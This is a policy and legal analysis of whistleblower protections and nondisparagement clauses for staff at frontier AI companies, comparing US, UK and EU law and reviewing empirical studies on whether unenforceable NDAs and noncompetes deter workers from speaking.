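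The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement and any member or committee of Congress, as well as to supervisors and others in the company who can deal with the problem. Under the bill, Ines could describe the failed test to a senator's staff without having to identify a law the company had broken.

Its ban on retaliation covers the "terms and conditions of employment or post-employment", and the word "post-employment" matters for exit agreements. If the company cancelled Ines's vested units because she had spoken to the senator's staff, she could argue that it had retaliated against her through terms that still bound them both after she left.

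The bill also provides that no contract can waive or alter its protections, and that an earlier agreement to arbitrate cannot keep a case out of court. A company could still legally offer a silence clause that conflicts with these protections, but could not enforce it. SB 53 goes further by forbidding the company to make such a contract at all.

The bill may also be weak on trade secrets, because it does not extend the Defend Trade Secrets Act's immunity to reports of dangers that are legal. If Ines's report included valuable technical details, the company might sue her for disclosing trade secrets. She would argue that the lawsuit was retaliation, and a court would have to decide.

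A whistleblower punished by the company would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could sue in federal court before a jury. If she won, she would receive reinstatement, twice her lost pay with interest, compensation, and legal fees. The bill allows up to six years for a lawsuit in some circumstances, but the initial complaint follows a procedure for airline whistleblowers that normally has a 90-day deadline. Unless Congress fixed the mismatch, someone who waited a year to complain could lose her case.

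Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Bullock and Arnold then thought it was as likely to pass as any AI measure, since industry had not substantially opposed it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. By early December there were no reports that either version had become law. Bills not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire.

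### Trading whistleblower protection for state law

The bill's House sponsors include Representative Jay Obernolte, who has also led efforts in Congress to preempt state AI regulation, meaning that federal law would override it. The draft that he and Representative Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would protect whistleblowers (Section 113) and suspend state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models (Section 121). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

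Section 113 differs from Grassley's bill mainly in what staff may report. It drops the separate category for security lapses, and its definition of an AI violation covers only breaches of federal law. It also adds any "lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under the statute that protects federal employees. That statute covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, so the draft seems to let AI staff report them too. But the statute was written for government workers, so a company could argue that a private researcher's warning cannot be a disclosure "under" it.

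Whistleblower groups had rejected such a bargain six months earlier. Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter to congressional leaders, said that federal protections "must never be traded for preemption". Its signers, who included Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, argued mainly that whistleblower laws usually protect people who report rule-breaking, so if Congress abolished the state rules, staff would keep only "the right to report violations of laws that no longer exist". They also wanted to keep SB 53's protection for people who report catastrophic risks that break no law.

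The argument is strongest against a federal law that protects only reports of violations. It is weaker against Grassley's bill, which also protects reports of dangers that no state has banned. But officials still need legal power to act on a warning, and state AI laws supply part of that power.

The June draft was also milder than the preemption the groups feared. Its suspension of state law would end after three years unless Congress renewed it, while Section 113 has no end date. General state laws, including Section 1102.5 and New York's Section 740, would survive. It is harder to predict whether SB 53's whistleblower terms would, because they apply only to AI developers but regulate how those developers treat staff rather than how they build models.

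The next version was worse for whistleblowers. Obernolte, Trahan and four others introduced it as a separate bill on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) traced it to the June draft. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no whistleblower protections. The bill would still stop states from imposing new obligations on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and the summary names SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the state laws the bill targets.

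Under that bill, federal law would require developers to follow their published safety frameworks but would give no new protection to staff who reported a breach. Staff in California could still rely on Section 1102.5, while those elsewhere would depend on any protection their own state offered. The dispute was still going on in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that a technology trade group was pressing for a single national set of rules.

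### Proposed amendments and employers' objections

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a think tank, want Congress to strengthen and pass Grassley's bill. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) set out the proposed amendments in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

They would delete the words "failure to appropriately respond", so that staff could report a danger regardless of what the company had done about it. They argue that the phrase forces a whistleblower to prove both the danger and the poor response, and lets a company defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. This argument overstates the burden somewhat, because the bill protects anyone who reasonably believes that the response was inadequate. But the phrase has no settled meaning in federal whistleblower law, and a researcher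 deciding whether to speak would have no rulings to rely on.

Another change would protect outside evaluators. A researcher at a group like METR may see that a developer has reported only its favorable test results, but the bill would not protect her because the developer doesn't employ her or pay her for work. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone given access to a company's nonpublic AI system under a written agreement with the company. They would also add violations of state AI laws to the list of things staff may report.

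Their most important proposal for exit agreements borrows from the SEC's Rule 21F-17. It would forbid companies to impose or maintain any confidentiality or nondisparagement agreement that "could reasonably be understood to prohibit or restrict" a protected report. They also suggest fining a company up to 1 percent of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation of the bill's ban on retaliation. A company with $5 billion in revenue could be fined up to $50 million per violation, compared with the $148,000 that Foot Locker paid the SEC.

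They also want the bill to mention equity. Median pay for Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, and roughly half of it is equity. The bill would double an employee's lost "back pay", but since *Shah v. Skillz* it has been doubtful whether courts would count unvested equity as pay. They also propose temporary permission to remain and work for staff on work visas, who can lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their job.

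Another proposal would presume retaliation if a company punished someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company proved otherwise. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. If her objection counted as a protected report, OpenAI would have to prove its reason for firing her. An employer could fairly object that someone who expected to be fired for poor work could file a report first and gain the same advantage.

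Employers could also object to the danger standard. Researchers often disagree about whether a model is safe to release, and one who loses the argument might describe the decision as a substantial danger. Bullock and Arnold reply that the bill only requires companies not to punish people for lawful reports. It does not delay a release. They note that even commentators who usually oppose AI regulation, such as the investor Martin Casado, have reacted favorably to whistleblower bills.

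The most serious objection concerns trade secrets, and the Institute for Law & AI shares it. Rivals might hire staff for their secrets, and a public account of a dangerous capability could help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. The institute proposes letting staff report a broad range of dangers but, if companies remain worried, protecting only reports made to a government office or hotline that can keep secrets. It would also establish that office in law so that staff know where to go. Grassley's bill names many possible recipients but creates no such office.

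### Warnings to the press and the public

None of these laws and bills protects a person who takes a warning to a newspaper. SB 53's list of recipients does not include journalists or the public, although a Bloomberg Government article describes the statute as banning agreements that stop staff from "speaking publicly".

Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure if the whistleblower had already reported the problem and nobody had acted within a reasonable time, if she reasonably believed there was an imminent and serious danger, or if she reasonably believed that official channels would be useless or lead to retaliation or a cover-up. The protection would not cover classified information. European Union law has a similar structure.

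They call this unprecedented in the United States, which is true for private-sector staff in most settings but not for government employees. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal whom the government had fired for telling a reporter about plans to remove marshals from some overnight flights. Section 113 refers to the law that protected him. The draft adopts that law's list of subjects that federal employees may report, but not their freedom to report them to the press.

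The trade-secret objection is weaker for some public warnings than for others. Publishing the method by which a model helped design a pathogen could be dangerous, but revealing that the company released the model after it failed its test gives a rival or a terrorist much less. Congress could protect disclosures about failed tests and release decisions without protecting disclosures of dangerous methods, though a company would often dispute which kind a warning was.

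Even the proposed amendment would leave ordinary criticism unprotected. Suppose Ines wrote an essay, based entirely on published reports, arguing that her former company takes safety less seriously than it did three years ago. She would reveal no secrets, but she might not describe a specific danger or a violation of law either, so she could still breach her nondisparagement clause. Legislators could protect that essay only by restricting the clause itself, regardless of what signers wanted to say, and none of these bills does so.

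## British and European law on silence clauses

Britain has no statute written for AI staff, but its general whistleblower law protects some warnings that no US law in force clearly covers. Since 1999, that law has voided contract terms that block such warnings, including warnings about dangers that break no law, and it sometimes protects people who go to a newspaper. The European Union's newer whistleblower law has also covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. Both laws protect criticism much less when it reveals no danger or wrongdoing.

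### What section 43J voids

Section 43J of Britain's *Employment Rights Act 1996* voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure. The rest of the term stays in force. The section applies to exit agreements as well as employment contracts. It sets no penalty for offering such a term, so a company may continue to do so.

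The definition of "worker" includes employees, agency staff, and most other people who personally do work for someone else without running their own business. Managers have the same protection as junior staff, which is not the case under US labor law. Former staff are also protected, because the Court of Appeal held in *Woodward v Abbey National* (2006) that an employer may not punish a whistleblower after the job has ended.

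The definition of "worker" is less clear in borderline cases. A law firm partner who lost her role after raising concerns about money laundering had to go to the Supreme Court to establish that partners could be workers, according to Protect, a British whistleblowing charity. Lena, the model tester on a six-month contract, would probably be a worker in London unless she was really running her own business. An official review in 2025 found that people considered the term vague, the law firm BDBF reports.

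The worker must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of six things: a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, danger to someone's health or safety, damage to the environment, or deliberate concealment of any of these. The danger doesn't have to be illegal or threaten a minimum number of people, as it does under SB 53. It can also arise abroad, so a researcher in London can report a decision made in California.

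A worker who turns out to be wrong can still qualify if the belief was reasonable. But the disclosure must contain information, and in *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018) the Court of Appeal held that this means enough specific facts to show one of the listed kinds of failure. "The company is reckless" would probably not be enough, while "the company released the model after it failed a biological weapons test" probably would. A disclosure does not qualify if making it is a crime, which matters to researchers who handle official secrets while testing models with the government.

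### Regulators and the press

A worker qualifies for protection most easily by telling her employer or a lawyer. She can also go straight to a "prescribed person", a regulator or official on a government list, if she reasonably believes that her information is substantially true and falls within that person's remit.

The list was not designed for AI. Britain has no general AI regulator, and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, does not appear to be on the list. The closest match may be the Health and Safety Executive, whose remit includes dangers to the public from work activities, though it deals mostly with places like factories and building sites. Members of Parliament are also listed, for any subject that a listed regulator handles. A worker could therefore tell her MP in private about a failed safety test. Meta's arbitrator appeared to forbid Sarah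 Wynn-Williams from having that kind of conversation.

The conditions for going to the press are stricter. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must be acting reasonably in the circumstances. She must also meet at least one of these conditions:

- She has already told the employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing.
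- She reasonably believes that the employer would punish her for telling either of them.
- No prescribed person covers the subject, and she reasonably believes that the employer would probably hide or destroy evidence if she told it.

In deciding whether a worker acted reasonably in disclosing a problem, a tribunal considers whom she told, how serious the problem was, whether it was likely to continue, and what the employer or regulator had done about it. It also considers whether she followed the employer's reporting procedure and whether she revealed information that the employer owed someone else a duty to keep confidential.

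If the problem is "of an exceptionally serious nature", she can go to a journalist first without meeting the extra condition. The Act does not define the phrase. A model that could help someone start an epidemic would probably qualify, but the company would argue that a failed test is only evidence of a possible danger. Protect's *43J*, a video guide, warns that the section is "not a magic bullet", because protection is much harder to get for disclosures to the media than for internal ones. The rule on personal gain could also exclude a paid interview or a memoir like *Careless People*.

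### A lifelong clause like the one reported at DeepMind

Suppose a research engineer in London named Priya resigns while bound by a lifelong nondisparagement clause like the one reported at DeepMind. She was a worker, and the clause is in an agreement with her employer, so section 43J applies. Whether the clause can still stop her from speaking depends on what she says and to whom.

A silence clause could not stop a former employee from telling her MP or the Health and Safety Executive that the company released a model after it failed a biological weapons test, provided she reasonably believed the subject was within their remit. She could also tell a newspaper if she met stricter conditions. She would have the same protection if she revealed that military software built on the company's models had mistaken civilians for soldiers in trials, unless doing so broke official secrets law.

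Her position would be weaker if she said only that an AI company should not work for the military, because that is a moral objection to a lawful business and reveals no danger or wrongdoing. The clause might also cover complaints about the company's lobbying or its leaders' judgment.

An essay based on published safety reports might be protected. Under section 43L of the Act, drawing someone's attention to information they already have can count as disclosing it. Priya could therefore argue that her essay is protected if it identifies a specific danger. A general argument that the company takes safety less seriously than it did three years ago would probably not qualify.

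If section 43J did not cover her statement, the company could still have trouble silencing her quickly. Under the Human Rights Act, an English judge normally may not block publication before trial unless the company is likely to win. In *Cream Holdings v Banerjee* (2004), the House of Lords lifted an order against a newspaper and a nightclub company's former accountant, who had given the paper documents about alleged corruption.

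The Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *ABC v Telegraph* (2018). It temporarily stopped a newspaper from reporting misconduct allegations against a businessman because the information probably came from people bound by settlement agreements. The complainants had taken independent legal advice and received substantial payments. Priya could point out that she accepted her clause as a condition of getting a job, with no separate payment and perhaps no legal advice.

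Section 43J may also fail to protect equity, because it covers only agreements with the employer, and the shares might come from an American parent company under a separate plan. If the parent canceled Priya's shares because she made a protected disclosure, she would have to argue that her employer was responsible for the cancellation.

### Harassment, crime and the call to cover AI insiders

Britain's recent changes to the law on nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) mostly concern harassment, discrimination and crime. Reports of sexual harassment have expressly counted as protected disclosures since 6 April 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *Discrimination and harassment changes*. The Employment Rights Act 2025 goes further by adding section 202A to the Employment Rights Act 1996. The new section will void any agreement that stops a worker from speaking about harassment or discrimination,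 or about the employer's response, no matter whom the worker tells.

Regulations will allow some exceptions. DLA Piper's *Employment Rights Act* lists proposed requirements for an "excepted agreement", including independent legal advice, the worker's informed written consent and a cooling-off period. According to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025*, the government planned to bring the rules into force in 2027 and apply them only to new agreements.

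On 24 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham moved the start to January. *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) states that victims of crime will then be free to speak to anyone, including the media, even if they have signed an NDA. Confidentiality terms in new agreements between workers and employers will no longer be able to silence anyone who has experienced or seen harassment at work. The government promised next steps for freelancers in 2027.

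The announcement does not mention AI, and Burnham does not seem to want a general ban. *Andy Burnham pledges crackdown on use of NDAs to 'silence' victims* (Mahmood, 2026) quotes the prime minister as writing that NDAs "should protect sensitive business information or commercial interests". An AI company would describe its safety test results as sensitive business information.

Two days later, Wynn-Williams gave the annual Orwell Lecture in London. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), which summarizes a *Guardian* report of 27 November, says that she welcomed the plan but wanted it to cover old agreements and protect AI insiders. "Make it retrospective, ban NDAs, allow people to speak," she said. She argued that parliaments, the press and the law are all outside the building, while "the people who know are on the inside."

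Extending the harassment rules to old agreements would help many people, but it would do little for Priya, since section 43J already applies to her contract and her problem is criticism that the section doesn't cover. A ban on all NDAs would allow that criticism but also remove protection for model weights and other secrets. A ban on lifelong nondisparagement clauses alone would solve most of the problem with much smaller drawbacks. It might not free Wynn-Williams, whose restrictions come from an American contract and arbitration.

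A consultation that attracted less attention may offer AI staff a better opportunity. In *Whistleblowing* (2026), the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade asks for views by 8 January 2027 on reforming the whistleblower rules in the 1996 Act, including section 43J. Respondents could ask the government to add the AI Security Institute to the list of prescribed persons, so that researchers could report a failed safety test to a body that understands it.

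### The EU directive and the AI Act

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in fields such as product safety, public health and data protection. Britain left the EU before the deadline for adopting it. The directive covers former staff, and Protect points out that European laws also cover self-employed people and volunteers, so Lena would not have to prove that she was a worker.

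Under Article 24 of the directive, no agreement, including one to arbitrate future disputes, can waive or limit these rights. Under Article 21, people who qualify for protection are not liable for breaking a promise of secrecy if they reasonably believed they had to do so to reveal the breach of law. This protection also covers trade secrets, where Grassley's bill is weak.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the directive to reports of AI Act violations. Before then, someone with a concern about an AI model had to fit it into one of the directive's other fields. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, but not Article 87. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI companies' staff written two months later, also gives August 2026 as Article 87's starting date.

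The AI Act's safety duties apply to companies that use at least 10^25 computing operations (a tenth of SB 53's threshold) to train a model and deploy it in the EU, unless the EU's AI Office exempts them. These companies must assess and reduce serious risks, so they could well violate the Act by releasing a model that had failed a biological weapons test without fixing it or adding safeguards. But the directive protects reports of breaches, so it would not protect a report of a danger that the company had handled as the law requires.

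Staff can report anonymously to the AI Office through an online tool, without telling the company first. Anyone in the world can send a tip, but Kodama and Chen explain that the directive's protection against retaliation applies to employees whose contracts are governed by EU law.

The EU's code of practice for AI developers may also protect people outside Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, but Meta has not. Signatories promise not to retaliate, including by legal action, against anyone who gives the authorities well-founded information, learned through their work, about serious risks from the company's models. The promise applies even if no law has been broken and the person has no European contract, so a researcher in San Francisco could cite it. But the promise is made to regulators, and she might not be able to enforce it in court.

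The directive protects public disclosure in three situations. A person may go public if she has reported to an authority and it has not taken appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She may go public at once if she reasonably believes that the breach poses an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as a risk of irreversible harm. She may also go public if a report to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing, for example because an official is colluding with the company.

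### The same warning in London, Paris and San Francisco

Suppose Ines's old company employs Priya in London, Camille in Paris, and Ben, who took over Ines's job, in San Francisco. Each has a contract with the same lifelong nondisparagement clause and a standard confidentiality clause, and each leaves in December 2026. They all want to say, "The company released its new model after it failed our test for helping people make biological weapons."

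| | Priya (London) | Camille (Paris) | Ben (San Francisco) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the release be illegal? | No | No, under French law | No, if the risk is catastrophic |
| Telling an authority | Protected if the subject is within its remit | Protected, including at the AI Office | Protected before he leaves; unclear afterward |
| Telling a newspaper | Protected if exceptionally serious, or often after telling the company, if reasonable | Protected if the danger is imminent or manifest, or if the authorities fail to act | No clear protection for the test result |
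| An essay using only published facts | Partly protected, where it identifies a specific danger | Depends mainly on free-speech law | Depends on California statutes and public policy |

French law gives Camille broader protection than the directive's minimum because it also covers people who reveal a threat to the public interest, whether or not the threat breaks a law. She must act in good faith and without direct payment.

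The three cases differ most in how the law protects someone who goes to a newspaper. Priya can meet one of the extra conditions for going to the press by telling her employer first, and an email to her manager is enough. She must still show that going to a journalist was reasonable, and giving the company time to respond would help. Camille can report to the AI Office and wait three months, or go public immediately if the danger is pressing. Ben can report to the attorney general on his last day, but that would not protect him if he repeated the test result to a reporter.

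A company would also find it harder to avoid these rules by choosing another jurisdiction's law. The 1996 Act applies to Priya's employment whichever country's law the contract names. EU rules stop a choice-of-law clause from depriving Camille of the mandatory protections of the country where she usually works.

An employment tribunal in London can award a whistleblower unlimited compensation for lost earnings, but each side usually pays its own lawyers, even if the whistleblower wins. Under California's SB 53, a whistleblower who wins can ask for legal fees.

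Publishing the essay is still risky in every city. In 2014 France's highest civil court upheld a promise by the newsreader Patrick Poivre d'Arvor not to disparage his former channel, TF1. The promise lasted 18 months and protected only specified people and programs. Camille's clause lasts for life and covers everything about the company, so she would have a good argument that it goes too far, but she would have to publish before a court could rule on it.

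## Studies of whether invalid clauses still silence people

Camille would have to publish her essay before a French court could tell her whether her clause was valid, and many people in her position would rather not take the risk. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *Deterring Unenforceable Terms*, argues that most nonlawyers think a signed contract binds them even if its terms are unenforceable, and that the companies that draft the contracts benefit from this mistake. No published study appears to have tested this on AI researchers. The closest evidence, from ordinary workers with NDAs or noncompetes (promises not to work for a rival), mostly supports Wilf-Townsend, though the measured effects on what people say are fairly small.

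### Employer reviews after three states narrowed NDAs

Laws that took effect in California, New Jersey and Illinois between January 2019 and January 2020 stopped employers from using NDAs in employment contracts to hide unlawful conduct at work. Trade secrets kept their protection. California's law covered any unlawful act in the workplace and applied to existing contracts, while the other two were narrower and applied only to new contracts. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) uses the laws to study reviews that current and former employees posted anonymously on the website Glassdoor between 2015 and mid-2021. In this study, "NDA" includes nondisparagement clauses, which employers often put in the same document.

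The researchers could not see which reviewers had signed an NDA, so they used data on 33,000 workers to estimate how common NDAs were in each of 15 industries. The share ranged from 41 percent of workers in construction to 70 percent in professional, scientific and technical services. If NDAs had been keeping people quiet, reviews should have become more negative after the laws, especially in industries where NDAs were common. They measured how much more ratings fell in those industries than in others within the three states, then subtracted the same difference for the rest of the country. This removes the effect of anything that affected all industries in a state equally, such as new harassment training rules, or that affected an industry equally nationwide.

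Across about 3.65 million reviews, they estimated that the laws would lower ratings by 0.27 stars in an industry where everyone had an NDA, compared with one where nobody did. NDAs cover about 60 percent of workers in an average industry, so the average effect was 0.27 × 0.6, or about 0.16 stars out of five. The same calculation gives the other effects:

| Outcome | Average in the sample | Estimated effect of the laws |
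|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 3.48 stars | Down 0.16 stars |
| One-star reviews | 14.3% | Up 2.3 percentage points |
| Five-star reviews | 32.3% | Down 4.7 points |
| Reviews mentioning harassment or bullying | 1.9% | Up 0.4 points |
| Negative reviews that hid the writer's job title | 16.0% | Down 3.6 points |

Reviewers also wrote about 8 percent more on the drawbacks of their jobs, but no more on the good points. People who write harsher reviews usually hide more about themselves, but after the laws they hid less, which suggests they had become less afraid of retaliation.

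The published version, *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026), has similar results. Ratings fell by about 6 percent and mentions of harassment rose by 24 percent, according to *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary from the Upjohn Institute, where Sojourner works. The fall in ratings was concentrated among companies that already had low ratings.

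The study cannot fully separate the effect of the contracts from other changes at the time. The laws also banned retaliation against people who spoke out, which might have encouraged them even if their contracts had stayed the same. And the laws grew out of the #MeToo movement, which drew attention to NDAs across the country. News coverage of NDAs in the three states peaked shortly before and during the laws' passage. Controlling for this coverage shrank the estimated effect on ratings by 20 percent and the effect on hidden job titles by 27 percent. Glassdoor had also changed its review form in December 2018, making job titles harder to leave out. Titles became more common in the other states too, so the comparison with those states should remove most of that problem.

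Glassdoor data may also understate how much NDAs silence people, because anonymity already gives reviewers some protection, though more than 100 employers have sued to learn who wrote reviews. People who speak under their own names have more to fear. Sockin and colleagues mention Pariss Athena, who described on a podcast the racism she had experienced at a large tech company. Almost as soon as the episode came out, she asked the host to take it down because she had forgotten about the NDA from her internship there.

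The researchers also looked at complaints to government agencies, which more directly test whether invalid clauses silence people. Even before these laws, NDAs could not take away a worker's right to file a discrimination charge with the EEOC, so any that stopped people from filing did so through fear or misunderstanding. After the laws, sexual harassment charges rose by an estimated 26 percent. But the EEOC data do not identify industries, so the researchers could only compare states, and charges by women had begun rising the year before. Workplace inspections prompted by safety complaints also rose, by an estimated 43 percent, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. That increase came a year late, during the pandemic, which gave workers new safety concerns to report. These results are weak evidence that invalid clauses deter protected reports.

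### What reached the press

*Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) examines whether the same laws led to more news stories. It covers 2,293 listed companies from 2018 to 2021 and compares those headquartered in the three states with those elsewhere. The average company was the subject of 3.9 business-press articles a quarter, and the laws added about 0.24, or roughly 6 percent. All of the increase was in nonfinancial news, such as stories about legal issues and crime. That fits with employees talking more, because the laws did not free anyone to reveal financial secrets.

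To check more directly whether employees played a role, the researchers searched the articles for signs that a journalist had spoken to staff or to an anonymous source. Such articles increased by 0.015 per company per quarter, or one extra article per company about every 17 years. This is a small increase, though a single article can matter a great deal. Some of the anonymous sources may have been bankers or lawyers rather than employees.

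The increase in nonfinancial news came from companies with large workforces and from those the press already covered heavily. Holstead and colleagues suggest that leaks are harder to trace at large companies and that journalists have more potential sources there. Leading AI companies get plenty of press attention, but only a handful of people may know about a particular safety test, so someone who reveals its result may be as easy to identify as an employee of a small firm.

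Neither study can measure the content or public value of what people had left unsaid. A review that complains about a rude manager and one that reveals a serious danger can have the same star rating. Holstead and colleagues found that share prices reacted more strongly to negative articles after the laws, so investors were probably learning something new, but share prices are a poor measure of danger to people other than investors. Both studies also observe only what people eventually said, so they can't show whether those who stayed silent before and after the laws knew something important.

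An early draft by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, comes closer to measuring the harm silence does. They found that after states limited NDAs, workplace safety and other working conditions improved and employers filled vacancies faster. If the result holds up, employers seem to behave better when staff can talk about them. They would not necessarily make safer products too, since job seekers care more about their own working conditions than about the company's customers.

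### Noncompetes that courts will not enforce

Unlike the NDA studies, which show what happened when the law changed, research on noncompetes can show how people behave under clauses that have long been invalid. California has refused to enforce noncompetes since 1872, yet 29.3 percent of firms based there still use them, according to figures cited by EIG, a think tank.

Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2018), in *Noncompetes and Employee Mobility*, used a 2014 survey of 11,505 American workers, about one in five of whom had a noncompete. On average, workers without one put their chance of leaving for a competitor within a year at 12.8 percent. Those with one put it about 2.5 percentage points lower than similar workers without one, and the difference was about the same whether or not their state enforced noncompetes. Noncompetes also contributed to workers' decisions to turn down about 40 percent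 of the offers they received from competitors. The published version, *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020), reports that workers often cited their noncompete as a reason for turning down offers even in states where it was unenforceable.

These are correlations, and the researchers call them descriptive. Companies that use noncompetes may be better places to work, in which case their staff would be less likely to leave anyway. People may also misremember why they turned down an offer. About two-thirds of those who had ever signed a noncompete said it had never affected a decision about changing jobs, so these clauses seem to influence a large minority of signers.

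Workers' beliefs about the law mattered more than the law itself. Those who expected their employer to sue and a court to enforce the noncompete were nearly 60 percentage points more likely to turn down an offer because of it. That difference shrank sharply after the researchers accounted for whether the employer had reminded the worker of the clause. A reminder was associated with a 39-point increase in the likelihood of turning down an offer because of the noncompete. This may be partly because employers remind the people they most expect to lose. Still, it suggests that a letter reminding workers of an invalid clause can do much to keep them from leaving. Starr and colleagues add that suing a few people publicly may have the same effect, so Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams could discourage others who signed similar agreements from speaking.

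This seems at first to conflict with the Glassdoor study, in which a change in the law did affect behavior. Publicity may explain the difference. The new NDA laws were in the news and came with a ban on retaliation, whereas California's rule dates from 1872 and few workers there read about it. If publicity is the reason, a recent, well-publicized decision to void a clause protects people much more than the clause's long-standing invalidity does.

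Unlike surveys, an experiment can settle whether the clauses themselves cause the difference. For *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr worked with two finance firms that made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters. The researchers randomly varied whether the contract had a noncompete, how prominent it was and how long it lasted. Removing the noncompete increased movement between the competing firms by 36 to 52 percent. Many of the recruiters seemed unaware of the clause until the firm wrote to them after the job ended. OpenAI's staff had likewise paid little attention to the release requirement in their onboarding papers.

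Every contract in the experiment also included a nondisclosure agreement, and removing the noncompete did not lead to any detectable leak of secrets. This suggests that an AI company can drop a broader restriction and rely on a confidentiality clause. But these were short freelance jobs, and few recruiters know anything as valuable as a model's weights. Because the experiment tested a noncompete, it also doesn't directly estimate how many people would speak if a company removed a nondisparagement clause.

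Experiments on apartment leases have found a similar effect. Researchers asked people to imagine a dispute with a landlord and varied what the lease said. Those who saw an unenforceable term were more likely to accept costs that the law put on the landlord. Many gave in even though the disputes were imaginary and they had nothing to lose by standing up for themselves.

### Telling people that a clause is invalid

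If people obey invalid clauses because they misunderstand the law, telling them the truth should help. Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, found that employees often believe noncompetes are enforceable even where they clearly are not, and make the same mistake about their own contracts. According to a review of the article on the legal website Jotwell, about 70 percent of employees in states that do not enforce noncompetes wrongly thought their state did, while about 75 percent of employees in states that do enforce them correctly thought so. These similar figures suggest that most employees assumed contracts are binding without knowing their own state's rule.

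The mistake also tends to last. People who wrongly believed that their noncompete was enforceable put less effort into looking for jobs with competitors, so they had fewer chances to meet someone who could correct them. Employers reinforced the belief. According to Jotwell, 71 percent of people with an unenforceable noncompete and an offer from a competitor had received a reminder about the noncompete, compared with about a third of similar employees.

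Prescott and Starr then told some employees what their state's law actually was. This changed their beliefs and what they said they would do, but some still considered an unenforceable noncompete when deciding whether to take a job. A person may reasonably do so to keep a promise, protect her reputation, or avoid a lawsuit she would eventually win. The experiment measured only people's stated plans, so it may overstate how much the information would change their behavior.

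This is also the best available evidence on carve-outs, since no published study appears to have tested whether adding one leads to more reports or whistleblower tips. A carve-out puts information about the law in the contract, and a sentence that says "you may report safety concerns to any government agency" would probably help some people. A reference to Section 7 would help fewer, because most readers would understand it no better than Timothy Batanian did when he received one at the Ohio chemical plant. Even a clear carve-out appears beside a much longer and more threatening list of prohibitions. An experiment could cheaply test whether carve-outs help by showing people different versions of an exit agreement and asking what they would report and to whom.

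### Whether the results apply to AI researchers

False beliefs about whether a clause is valid could last longer for nondisparagement clauses than for noncompetes. Someone who obeys an invalid noncompete gives up a better job, so she has a strong reason to check whether it is valid. When a researcher obeys an invalid nondisparagement clause, most of the harm falls on other people. She loses little by keeping quiet, so she may never ask a lawyer. However, she can speak anonymously, while it is hard to work for a competitor in secret.

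AI researchers also have much more money at stake than most of the people in these studies, which pushes them toward silence. None of the studies measured the effect of a threat to vested equity, but the example of Ines showed that even a small chance of losing it can make the expected cost of speaking very high. Money that the company cannot take away has the opposite effect. In the 2014 survey, the most educated workers were the most likely to leave and wait for a noncompete to expire, perhaps because they could afford to. A researcher who has already sold her shares can afford a lawsuit better than a Glassdoor reviewer can, but one whose wealth is mostly in units that her old company could cancel may be in a weaker position than either.

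Access to good lawyers should make it easier to speak, at least where the law is clear. A lawyer can tell a researcher in California that her noncompete is void, but may only be able to say that the law is uncertain if she asks about telling a newspaper about a failed safety test. Education alone does not seem to stop noncompetes from influencing people. Among people who had signed one, about 41 percent of those with more than a bachelor's degree said a noncompete had influenced a decision about changing jobs, compared with 30 percent overall. The more educated group was also more likely to have stayed with an employer for fear of being sued. That fear may be justified, since companies have more reason to sue people who know valuable things.

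The small job market mostly gives people reasons to stay silent. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, many of their staff know each other, and a future employer may not want to hire a critic. The signer at METR who wanted to be known for keeping agreements would have had that reason to stay silent even if the clause was invalid. People at a rival company might admire someone for criticizing their competitor, but they would also wonder whether she would later criticize them too.

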